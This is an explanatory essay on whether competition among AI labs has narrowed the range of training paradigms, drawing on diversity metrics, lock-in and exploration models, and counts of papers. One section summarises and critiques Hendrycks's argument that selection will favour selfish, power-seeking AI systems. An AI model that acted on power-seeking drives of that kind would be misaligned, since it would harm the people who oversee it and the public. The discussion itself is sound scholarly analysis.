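# Competition among AI labs and the diversity of training paradigms

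## What a training paradigm is and how its diversity can be measured

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make them in much the same way. As far as public documents show, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all start with a large neural network, train it to predict vast quantities of text and other data, and then refine it with rewards for good answers. AI research used to be more varied. Some groups built programs that followed hand-written rules, others evolved systems by trial and error, and others trained neural networks for a single task.

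The current similarity between training methods raises two questions. The first is whether competition between developers causes it by eliminating methods that do one job very well but adapt poorly to others. This would happen through selection, the process by which methods spread or disappear because their users gain or lose money, staff, computing power or prestige. The second is whether a wider range of methods would make AI safer or more dangerous.

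Whether competition caused labs to converge on one training method and whether that convergence makes AI less safe are separate questions. If competition had eliminated every serious rival to today's method, nobody would yet know whether the loss did any harm, since the rivals might have been harder to control. If engineers had instead converged only because one method plainly worked, a hidden flaw in that method would still affect every lab's products. Answering either question requires first deciding what counts as one method and how to count several.

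### How a frontier model is made

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Most leading general models now use an arrangement of layers called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its defining feature, attention, lets the model draw more on the parts of the input most relevant to the word or image patch it is processing.

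In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers can repeat this trillions of times because the text already contains the right answers, so no human has to mark the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives.

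Developers then train the base model on human preferences. People compare or rate its answers, and the developer rewards the model for producing answers like the ones people preferred. Developers often train a second model to predict these judgments, so that a person doesn't have to judge every answer.

When a computer can check the result, developers can replace human raters with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers also train these models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, which takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages of training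 and from computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger.

### What counts as one method

A training paradigm is a way of making an AI system, defined by its architecture, training objective, data and source of feedback. A large enough change to any of these makes a different paradigm. The dominant paradigm uses a transformer, trained first to predict the next token and later to earn reward. The data are web text, images, code and a growing amount of material that other models wrote. The feedback comes first from the text itself, then from human raters and automatic checkers.

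There is no fixed threshold for how much training methods must share to count as one paradigm, so whether the labs are alike depends on the level at which they are compared. At the level of deep learning (many-layered neural networks that learn from examples), the frontier labs all belong to one paradigm, and so does AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structure of biological molecules. At the level of the broad recipe (a transformer, pretraining, and training on preferences and checkable rewards), the chatbots still share a paradigm, but AlphaFold 3 falls outside it. At a finer level, the labs almost certainly differ in the proportions of their data, the design of their rewards and the share of computing power that each stage gets. Similarly, in Scott Alexander's family tree of AI methods in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, how new a "new paradigm" looks depends on the common ancestor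 one picks.

The right level at which to measure diversity depends on the purpose. A researcher whose tools analyze the internals of transformers needs to know how much architectures vary. Someone worried that every model has learned the same falsehood would look at how much the training data varies, since changing the architecture would do little to reduce that risk.

Methods also differ in the range of tasks they can handle. A small classifier trained only on messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam can sort an inbox at a tiny fraction of the cost of running a large language model. It is locally efficient, meaning that it gives the best result for its cost on one task. The large model can sort the mail too, and with little change it can also translate a message, summarise it or draft a reply, which makes the method behind it versatile. Both properties are matters of degree,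 and a method can have both. The claim about competition is that versatile methods draw money and staff away from methods like the small classifier, even for jobs where the small classifier remains the better choice.

### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) compared how ecologists, economists and energy analysts talk about diversity and found the same three properties throughout. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the total is spread across them, and disparity is how different the types are from each other. Increasing any one of these increases diversity, other things being equal, but none is sufficient alone.

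People tend to forget disparity, although the other two properties depend on it, because nobody can count types before deciding what separates one from the next. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that runs equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas has four sources but is less diverse than an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewables, which has three. "Renewables" could itself be split into wind, solar, tidal and other sources. Similarly, ten labs with ten versions of the transformer may well be less diverse than fewer labs with more distinct approaches.

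Variety and balance combine in a standard measure, Shannon entropy. If p is the share of the total that belongs to each type, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all types. Suppose four of five labs use one method and the fifth uses another. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and

```
H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8) − (0.2 × ln 0.2)
  = 0.179 + 0.322
  ≈ 0.50

effective number = e^0.50 ≈ 1.65
```

The entropy of 0.50 is easier to interpret when converted to its exponential. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains this exponential as an "effective number" of types, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity. Complete uniformity would give 1, and an even split between two methods would give 2. Five labs, with four using one method and the fifth using another, therefore count as about 1.65 methods.

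That figure depends on how the labs are weighted, and the calculation weights them equally. If the dissenting lab had only 5% of the computing power, weighting by computing power would lower the effective number to about 1.22. Weighting by money, researchers or users would give other numbers, and no choice is neutral. Computing power better reflects where the effort goes, while counting labs equally is closer to measuring how many independent decisions people have made.

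The larger defect is that 1.65 doesn't reflect how different the two methods are. The figure is the same whether the fifth lab uses a transformer with a slightly modified attention mechanism or has given up neural networks altogether. Stirling's formula accounts for this difference by multiplying the shares of each pair of types by the distance between them, then adding up the results. If the distance is 1 for wholly unlike methods and, say, 0.1 for near-copies, the five labs score 0.16 when the fifth has given up neural networks and 0.016 when it has only modified the attention mechanism.

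Stirling acknowledges that distances such as the 0.1 are judgements on which reasonable people will differ, and presents the formula as a tool for comparing perspectives rather than measuring an objective quantity. For AI methods, there is no agreed scale of distance. A model that reasons in its internal numbers, without writing anything out, could be a small departure from today's paradigm in architecture, but it would be a very large one for anybody who relies on reading the chain of thought to supervise the model.

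Van Dam also points out that distances between pairs can miss how types resemble each other. Suppose there are three methods with three features each. In one arrangement, the only shared feature is common to all three methods. In the other, each pair shares a feature that the third method lacks. Every pair is equally similar in both arrangements, so Stirling's formula gives 4/15 for each. Van Dam's alternative, which looks at the overlap of features across the whole set, gives 2.08 for the first arrangement and 1.89 for the second, because the first has seven distinct features and the second has six. Someone worried about a single point of failure would rank them the other way round, because a flaw in the common feature would affect all three methods, while a flaw in any one feature of the second arrangement would affect at most two. So even a measure that covers all three of Stirling's properties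 can rank sets of methods in the wrong order for a particular safety concern.

Diversity is a property of a whole system, so a lab with an unusual method adds to paradigm diversity only in relation to what the other labs do. Stirling complains that advocates often call a favoured option "diverse" when they like it for other reasons. Deliberate diversification also means putting effort into options that look worse on their own, and giving up some standardisation and economies of scale. Stirling writes the value of a system as the performance of its separate elements plus a term for the portfolio as a whole, and the second term can be negative. The safety question about AI is largely a dispute over whether that term is positive or negative.

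### What the leading labs share, and how much outsiders can know

The best recent material for comparing closed labs comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the stated purpose as transparency about data, so that people can exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. The summaries were not intended for comparing training methods, but the shared template allows them to be read side by side. Two examples from the summer of 2026 are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

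| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each, in part as transcripts or captions | "Not applicable" |
| Named public web dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Text from other models | Yes, including GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 | Yes, including unreleased Anthropic models |
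| Less usual sources | Examples of office work that professionals wrote | Physical texts that the company acquired |

Both companies also run their own web crawlers and train on some of their users' conversations. Their broad recipes are clearly similar. The one large difference in the table, audio and video, is smaller than it looks. Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data, so some spoken material apparently reaches Claude as text. OpenAI describes Astra as a text-output model that takes in audiovisual content through captions, transcripts and similar text. Part of the difference may come from how the two companies filled in the form.

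Agreement on the size of training data is also weak evidence. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) marks the same size range for text, but that range has no upper limit, so two models in it could differ tenfold in training text. Model names are also poor units for counting. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document, and Google explains there that the later members build on Gemini 3 Pro.

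These summaries cover two of the four parts of a training paradigm, data and, briefly, feedback (Anthropic mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning"). The template has no field for architecture or training objective. Other company documents add a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety document, has only a few short paragraphs on data and training. In them, OpenAI confirms that its reasoning models learn to produce a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, but does not explain how the rewards work or what share of the computing power went to reinforcement learning.

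Outside assessors have found similarly thin disclosure across the industry. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 of the EU summaries and thought another 20 were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of the 39 a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Disclosure about architecture is worse. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group covering basic model information, including size and architecture. The average total score fell 17 points in a year to 41, though the researchers had also made several indicators stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among the subjects on which the entire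 industry is opaque, so an outsider who wanted to weight methods by computing power would mostly have to guess the weights.

Companies that release their models' weights are a partial exception. Anyone who downloads such a model can see its architecture, though the files don't reveal the training data or the rewards. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, and they scored only 32 and 26 on the Stanford index.

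The claim that the frontier labs use the same paradigm is well supported for the broad recipe but close to untestable for the finer details. The closed labs probably still use transformers, which is a reasonable inference from general accounts of the field, from what their researchers published before the companies became secretive, and from the open models that compete with theirs. But a lab could replace a large part of the transformer without announcing it and still fill in the European template exactly as it did before.

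## What economic and scientific models predict about competition

Economists and philosophers of science were modelling competition between methods long before large language models existed. Their examples are reactors, video recorders, cotton mills and medical treatments. Some of their models predict that competition narrows the range of methods in use, and others predict that it widens the range. The prediction usually depends on a few assumptions about costs, what each competitor knows, and who keeps the gains from a discovery.

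### One method for many tasks

Economies of scope are the savings a producer makes by using the same equipment or knowledge for several jobs. Suppose a general method costs 100 to develop and 1 to adapt to each task, while a specialised method costs 20 to build and does only one task.

```
cost of covering k tasks

general method:       100 + k
specialised methods:  20 × k

k = 5:    105 against 100
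k = 6:    106 against 120
k = 10:   110 against 200
```

Specialised methods are cheaper for up to five tasks, and the general method is cheaper for six or more. Once a developer has spent the 100, though, that threshold no longer matters, because each further task costs it only 1, against 20 for anyone who builds a specialised system. The developer can then undercut specialists even in a niche far too small to have justified spending 100. It still wants to recover the 100, and with ten tasks it breaks even at a price of 11 each. At 19 each, it makes a profit of 80 and still undercuts every specialist.

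This isn't wasteful, since ten tasks now cost 110 instead of 200. Dropping a specialist would be a mistake only if its difference from the general system were worth more than the 19 saved, for instance because it fails on different cases and so can catch the general system's errors. Everyone shares that kind of benefit, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it, and the price doesn't reflect it.

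Running costs can reverse the result. If each use of the general system costs 0.002 more than each use of a specialised one, the saving of 19 disappears after 9,500 uses, and a spam filter processes that many messages quickly. A specialist that has already spent its 20 can also keep selling as long as its price covers its running costs. So economies of scope should eliminate specialised methods first in small, infrequent jobs, and specialists should last longer in high-volume jobs or where customers will pay for accuracy that the general system can't reach.

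A new general method is at a greater disadvantage than an existing specialist. Its developer must spend the full 100 to compete for tasks that the established method can take on for 1 each. The cost structure that removes specialists therefore also protects the incumbent from an equally good general rival.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

The costs in that example never change, but many technologies get better or cheaper as more people use them. Users find faults, engineers build accessories, and universities train students in whatever employers already use. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. A related idea from AI research is the "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because it happens to suit the available chips.

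The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built the standard model of what happens under increasing returns. He had worked through it earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever pays them more at that moment, and keep it. Half of them, the R buyers, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S buyers, prefer B. The order in which they arrive is random. Each technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen it, written n_A and n_B. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

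| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | 10 + n_A | 6 + n_B |
| S buyer | 6 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first every buyer takes their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. An S buyer will choose A over B when 6 + n_A exceeds 10 + n_B, which first happens when A leads by five. From then on, every buyer takes A, and each adoption lengthens the lead. Either A or B will eventually lead by five, which takes 25 adoptions on average with these numbers.

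Neither technology is better in this example, yet the market is certain to settle on one of them. If R buyers preferred A by eight instead of four, B would need a lead of nine before they chose it, and A would win 9 times in 14. An observer who knew all the payoffs could calculate those odds but couldn't predict which technology would win.

With diminishing returns, the same model instead predicts that technologies share the market, because buyers drift towards whichever one has fallen behind. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as good dam sites run out. Technologies can also share the market under increasing returns if the improvements eventually level off. Differences between users can also keep more than one technology in use. In cotton spinning, the ring frame was efficient but worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, while the older mule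 was less efficient but handled a wider range. Mills had access to different raw cotton, so both machines stayed in use for decades, into the 1920s.

Arthur warns that under increasing returns, a technology's dominance does not mean it was the best. Petrol engines beat steam in cars after one or two petrol designs gained a temporary advantage between 1896 and 1898, but he cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have done as well or better with the same development. The model therefore challenges technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a path nobody chooses. Lock-in is also hard to prove, because the losing technology never received the investment that would have shown how good it could get.

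The best-known industrial case shows that difficulty. Cowan (1990) used the theory in *Nuclear Power Reactors* to explain why most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Light water was reputed to be inferior to other designs, but the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. It therefore had a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time the alternatives were ready. According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed more likely to dominate civilian nuclear power, and light water's position is even stronger among later plants.

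In Cowan's history, a military customer chose the design for reasons that had little to do with power stations, and competition then failed to reverse the choice. The case is therefore evidence that a head start can last, but it is much weaker evidence that competition itself leads to the wrong method.

### Whether harmful lock-in happens

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices constrain later ones but doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse option they could have avoided. They distinguish three claims that people often confuse. The first is that an early choice can last without doing harm, as when two options are equally good. The second is that an early choice can turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. The third is that people can end up with the worse option even though they knew,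 or could have found out, that another was better and had a feasible way to get it. Only the third, in their view, is a market failure, and evidence for the first two can't establish it.

Arthur's 1989 article gives an example in which the first person to adopt technology A receives a payoff of 10 and the first to adopt technology B receives 4. B's payoff rises faster with adoption, and B becomes the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people have adopted it. Early adopters who consider only their immediate payoff will choose A, so no one adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers who knew all the payoffs would foresee a large market and choose B from the start.

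Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria, meaning that nobody would gain by switching alone. Someone who expects all the others to pick A, for example, would get only 4 by choosing B. Foresight therefore helps only if people also expect each other to use it, and Arthur notes that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

The stronger part of the reply is that someone who owned technology B could subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies and the owner of A only 1,450, so the better technology should win. The history of video recorders is also evidence against the power of a head start. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines outsold it within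 months of their launch there because their larger cassettes held longer recordings. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but added that less was known about other settings.

The ownership argument applies to AI only where somebody can own the technology. A company owns its model and can sell it below cost to build a market, much as the owner of B would. A training paradigm is harder to own. Google's researchers published the transformer, and Google's competitors built their products on it. If a lab spent heavily to show that a new paradigm works, its rivals might well adopt it within a few years, and the lab then couldn't recover the subsidy.

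It is also hard to accuse the AI industry of avoidable error, because nobody has shown that a neglected paradigm would beat the current one. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, critics can allege at most an unlucky choice made in ignorance. But how much a field knows about its alternatives depends on how much it spends on investigating them. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. A planner in that model would pay for some trials that no individual user would, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the resulting failure could in principle be corrected.

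### Why a lab might leave exploration to others

Exploration means trying uncertain new methods, and exploitation means improving the method already known to work. Suppose two labs each decide whether to explore. Exploring costs a lab 3 and produces knowledge worth 4, but half of that value goes to the other lab through publications, departing staff and the visible behaviour of products. A lab that explores therefore spends 3, and both labs gain 2. The first number in each cell is Lab 1's payoff.

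| | Lab 2 explores | Lab 2 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 explores** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Lab 1 exploits** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each lab does better by exploiting, whatever the other does. So both exploit and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had explored. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the labs' incentives in similar terms.

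The dilemma disappears if less than a quarter of the knowledge leaks, because an explorer then keeps more than the 3 it spent and both labs explore without any agreement. Secrecy therefore encourages exploration in this model, so the goals of making labs more open and more varied conflict. A merger would also encourage exploration, since a single company would spend 3 and collect the full 4. In this model, breaking up a large lab would reduce exploration unless something else made up for it.

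Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a related conclusion without assuming that rivals copy each other immediately. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), he argues that markets put too little research into alternative technologies, meaning those that few people use yet but that will matter later, because each innovation eventually replaces the one before it. Suppose a company improves a technology that won't be profitable for ten years, and each year there is a 20% chance that someone else's invention replaces the improvement. The chance that the improvement lasts long enough to earn anything is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases the company earns nothing, even though society benefits because later inventors built on its work.

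Kortum's (2012) *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* illustrates Acemoglu's argument with electric cars. An improved electric car would have earned little at the time because there was no mass market for electric cars yet. MIT News' *The world is in the market for some clean-energy breakthroughs* quotes Acemoglu's summary that "too much research will be devoted to currently successful product and technology lines".

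In Acemoglu's model, differences among researchers partly remedy the shortage. Some have unusual skills or care about an unfashionable problem, and they work on it even when other work would be more profitable. Anything that makes researchers more alike, or gives managers more control over what they work on, would weaken this remedy. The shortage also depends on the alternative eventually proving useful. If today's paradigm stays ahead indefinitely, spending on research into its rivals brings no return.

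### How research communities divide their effort

Universities and scientists compete for credit more than for sales, and philosophers of science have asked whether this competition spreads researchers across enough approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that what is best for a community can differ from what looks best to each member. If everyone joins the most promising project, nobody will be working on an alternative in case it fails.

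Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B. With enough people, A has an 80% chance of working and B, independently, has a 40% chance. The first researcher on a method raises its chance of working to half of that maximum, and each additional researcher closes half of the remaining gap.

| On A | On B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% |
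| 9 | 1 | 79.8% | 20.0% | 83.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 79.4% | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 78.8% | 37.5% | 86.7% |

In this model, competition for credit produces a diversity of methods that would be lost if every researcher simply chose the more promising one. The community has the best chance of success with six of its ten researchers on method A and four on method B, but if each wanted only to work on the likelier method, all ten would choose A. Suppose instead that they want credit, and that a method that works earns one unit, shared equally among the people who worked on it. With all ten on A, each can expect 0.08 units, while the first to switch to B can expect 0.20. Researchers keep switching until seven are on A and three on B, where nobody gains by moving again and the community's chance of success is almost as high as it can be.

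This good result depends on a lone researcher having some chance of success. If B had no chance until five people were working on it, the first to leave A would get no credit, so all ten would stay. This is Arthur's increasing returns within a research community. Credit-seeking should produce a good spread of effort when a graduate student can test an idea on a few chips, but a paradigm that shows its value only after an expensive training run is closer to the case in which everyone stays with A.

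Researchers also influence each other through the results they report. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) models scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods of uncertain quality. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, shares the results with connected colleagues, and updates their beliefs before choosing again. A good method with unlucky early results can lose all its users. Because scientists gather evidence only on the method they are using, nobody then produces the results that would show the abandoned method is good.

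Suppose the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%. A scientist who tries the new method five times has a 32% chance of seeing two or fewer successes, which makes it look worse than the familiar one. If the whole field hears this result at once and trusts it, it drops the better method. If only a few colleagues hear it, others keep trying the new method and may correct the error. Zollman found that communities with sparser communication settled on the better method more often, but took longer. Stubborn scientists, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, had a similar effect. Combining sparse communication with great stubbornness kept communities divided for too long.

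Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general this was in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by varying the model's settings. Restricting communication helped only in a small part of the range, where learning was especially hard because there were few scientists, few trials in each round, or a very small difference between the methods. Elsewhere, more communication was at least as good. The example above helps explain why. With fifty trials instead of five, the chance that the better method looks worse falls from 32% to about 6%, so there are fewer misleading results for isolation to protect against.

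AI research probably falls on both sides of that line. Thousands of researchers run small experiments and publish them, so the field can easily learn about anything that shows up at small scale. But a full-scale comparison of two paradigms is so expensive that the field might see only one or two, and a single disappointing run could settle the question for years.

### Why competition might widen the range

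Many standard economic models predict that competing companies will try to offer different products, because companies that sell identical ones can compete only on price, which reduces their profits. This doesn't necessarily make training methods more diverse, since customers seldom care how a product was developed. Two labs can offer chatbots that differ in price, speed, tone and privacy terms while using the same paradigm. Differentiation encourages new paradigms only when a different method gives customers something they can notice and the established method can't supply, such as much faster answers or the ability to run on a phone.

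New companies also have less to lose from replacing the current method. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962 about monopolists and invention. Suppose an established lab earns 100 from the current method, and a new method would earn 120 instead but cost 50 to develop. The established lab would spend 50 to gain 20, so it declines. An entrant with no existing business would spend 50 to gain 120. The threat of entry can change the established lab's decision, since it then stands to lose the 100 anyway. If newcomers can raise the money and keep enough of the gain, competition from them therefore encourages the replacement of current methods, which the exploration dilemma discourages.

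Richard Nelson's 1961 analysis of parallel research showed that uncertainty gives even a single organisation a reason to pursue several methods at once. If two unrelated approaches each have a 30% chance of working, trying both gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. With a prize of 100, the second approach raises the expected winnings by 21, so it is worth funding at any cost below that. A second team on the same approach adds little if the approach itself fails. The calculation favours variety when tests are cheap and the prize is large. In AI the prize is enormous, but full-scale tests are very expensive.

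### Is this natural selection?

The selection among methods discussed so far needn't closely resemble biological evolution, but in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the much stronger claim that natural selection will act on AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out and criticises his argument. Hendrycks started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, that the variations affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit them. He argued that AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers retain and copy features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects competition to favour AI systems that are selfish and seek power.

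Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions, but they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and that AI development is a marginal case. In textbook evolution, variation is blind, changes are small, and traits pass from parents to offspring. AI engineers choose changes with some idea of their effect, make large jumps, and borrow freely from competitors. They see domestication as a closer comparison. Competition among dogs bred by humans is also ruthless, but the breeders set the criteria and can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

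Hendrycks was writing about the character of AI systems, not the uniformity of their training methods, but the features that Boudry and Friederich list affect both. Borrowing is probably the most important. A lab that loses out to a rival can copy the rival's method in its next model, whereas a species usually can't copy another's organs, so it shrinks or dies out. Paradigm diversity can therefore collapse without any company failing, and the number of competitors is a poor guide to the number of methods. Borrowing also makes the loss of a method less final, because somebody can revive it from the papers and code left behind, though the people who knew how to make it work may have moved on.

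Foresight can either increase or reduce the diversity of training methods. Investors, unlike evolution, can accept a worse design now for the sake of a better one later. But funders who share the same forecast can also abandon a method before anyone has tried it properly. In the comparison with domestication, the outcome depends on what the breeders want. If customers and investors reward breadth, versatile methods will spread. If hospitals or regulators insist on a narrow system that they can verify, the same competitive pressure will keep narrow methods in use.

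### Which assumptions fit the AI industry

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found significant economies of scale and scope in the market for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. They warned that the market might tip towards a few companies, but tipping is hard to forecast. In a September 2023 draft, they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers.

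The leading products were also close substitutes at that time. Based on the leaderboard scores, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second in a given comparison, and a 58% chance of beating the fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought prices barely covered running costs, and compare this to Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut each other until no profit is left. In the cost example, if two developers have each spent 100 on a general method, this kind of competition pushes the price of a task towards 1, and neither developer recovers its 100.

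Competition that fierce puts specialists under more pressure than in the original example, because they face a price of 1 instead of 19. It also leaves the labs little sales income to spend on exploration, so the money has to come from investors or another part of the business. The variety the industry can afford then depends heavily on what those backers believe. The fast replacement that drives Acemoglu's result was also present, since all four top labs had released or updated their best model within the previous three months.

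Any company with enough money could enter the market. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Arrow's argument suggests that a newcomer like xAI would try a different approach, since it had no existing business to protect. Yet as far as public documents show, xAI used the same broad recipe as the other labs. This is only one case, but it fits the view that a newcomer that needs billions of dollars quickly will choose the method investors already trust.

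Google fits the model of parallel research better. Korinek and Vipra describe a wide portfolio at Google DeepMind beyond language models, including AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which together performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting one method per company would miss this variety.

Arthur's model fits AI least well in its details. Its buyers are small, choose once and cannot influence the technology, whereas AI has a few large labs that choose again with every new generation of models. A utility that buys a reactor is committed for decades, while a lab could in principle change its architecture within a year or two. Everything around the architecture lasts longer, including the chips, the software and the skills of the staff. Lock-in is plausible to the extent that these suit only one paradigm, which Arthur's model does not measure.

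The other results depend on quantities that are just as uncertain. The exploration dilemma disappears if labs can keep most of what they discover to themselves, but no one outside the labs knows how much leaks. In Kitcher's model, researchers spread out if a small team can make progress on a new paradigm, and crowd together if progress requires a frontier-scale training run.

Even with good data, the fact that all the labs use one paradigm would not show why they do. The cause could be economies of scope, lock-in or underfunded exploration, or the transformer could simply be the best method anyone has found. These explanations imply different histories. If the transformer won on merit, its rivals should have lost fair tests in which they had comparable money and effort behind them. If lock-in or underfunded exploration was responsible, researchers should have abandoned the rivals before anyone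 ran such tests. If economies of scope were responsible, specialised systems should have remained in use for high-volume and high-accuracy work but lost the small jobs.

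## What counts of papers, citations and benchmarks show

University researchers publish most of their work and companies publish some of theirs, so anyone can count the papers on a given subject or method. If competition is eliminating methods, the loss should appear in these counts. Researchers who have counted agree that deep learning has grown enormously, but they disagree about whether the field as a whole has narrowed.

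### Counting topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. To identify the AI papers, they started with just under 89,000 in arXiv's categories for AI, machine learning and neural computing, then added papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often. Papers from after 2018 made up 60% of the resulting set.

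An algorithm then sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics. It linked words that appeared in the same abstracts and grouped those that formed clusters in the resulting network, such as "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The researchers discarded 193 topics as too generic or too hard to interpret.

They measured diversity in three ways. The first was the balance of papers across topics. The second was Stirling's formula, for which they counted topics as further apart the less often they appeared in the same paper. The third, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. A field with nearly all its papers on one topic could still score highly on this measure if the few remaining papers were varied enough.

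On the first two measures, diversity rose steeply after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly, then levelled off in most versions. Klinger and colleagues call this broadly consistent with a narrowing of AI research, but a plateau is weak evidence of narrowing. By their main measures, the field was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012.

The plateau seems solid. The researchers checked it with three robustness tests. In one, they defined AI papers by citations instead of vocabulary. In another, they used a different topic algorithm on 50,000 papers, and in the third, they drew 1,000 papers from each year so that the boom years couldn't dominate. They ran each test twenty times, choosing the number of topics at random each time. The rise and plateau generally reappeared, sometimes with a decline at the end, though Weitzman's measure was less consistent.

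A more serious problem is that a topic isn't a training paradigm. The list of topics includes methods such as reinforcement learning, but also advertising, medical scans, pandemics and law. A team that trains one kind of neural network on scans and then on advertising clicks adds two topics but no new paradigm. Klinger and colleagues attribute the rise in diversity partly to deep learning's spread into new settings, so topic diversity may have grown because a single method was becoming dominant.

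### Counting methods

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, came closer to counting paradigms. They searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning surged from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

When Koch and Peterson say the other approaches "effectively faded away", they are describing those approaches' share of the field. If a method keeps producing 100 papers a year while the field grows from 1,000 to 5,000, its share falls from 10% to 2% even if no one abandons it. The older methods seem to have kept roughly the same number of researchers but failed to attract the newcomers.

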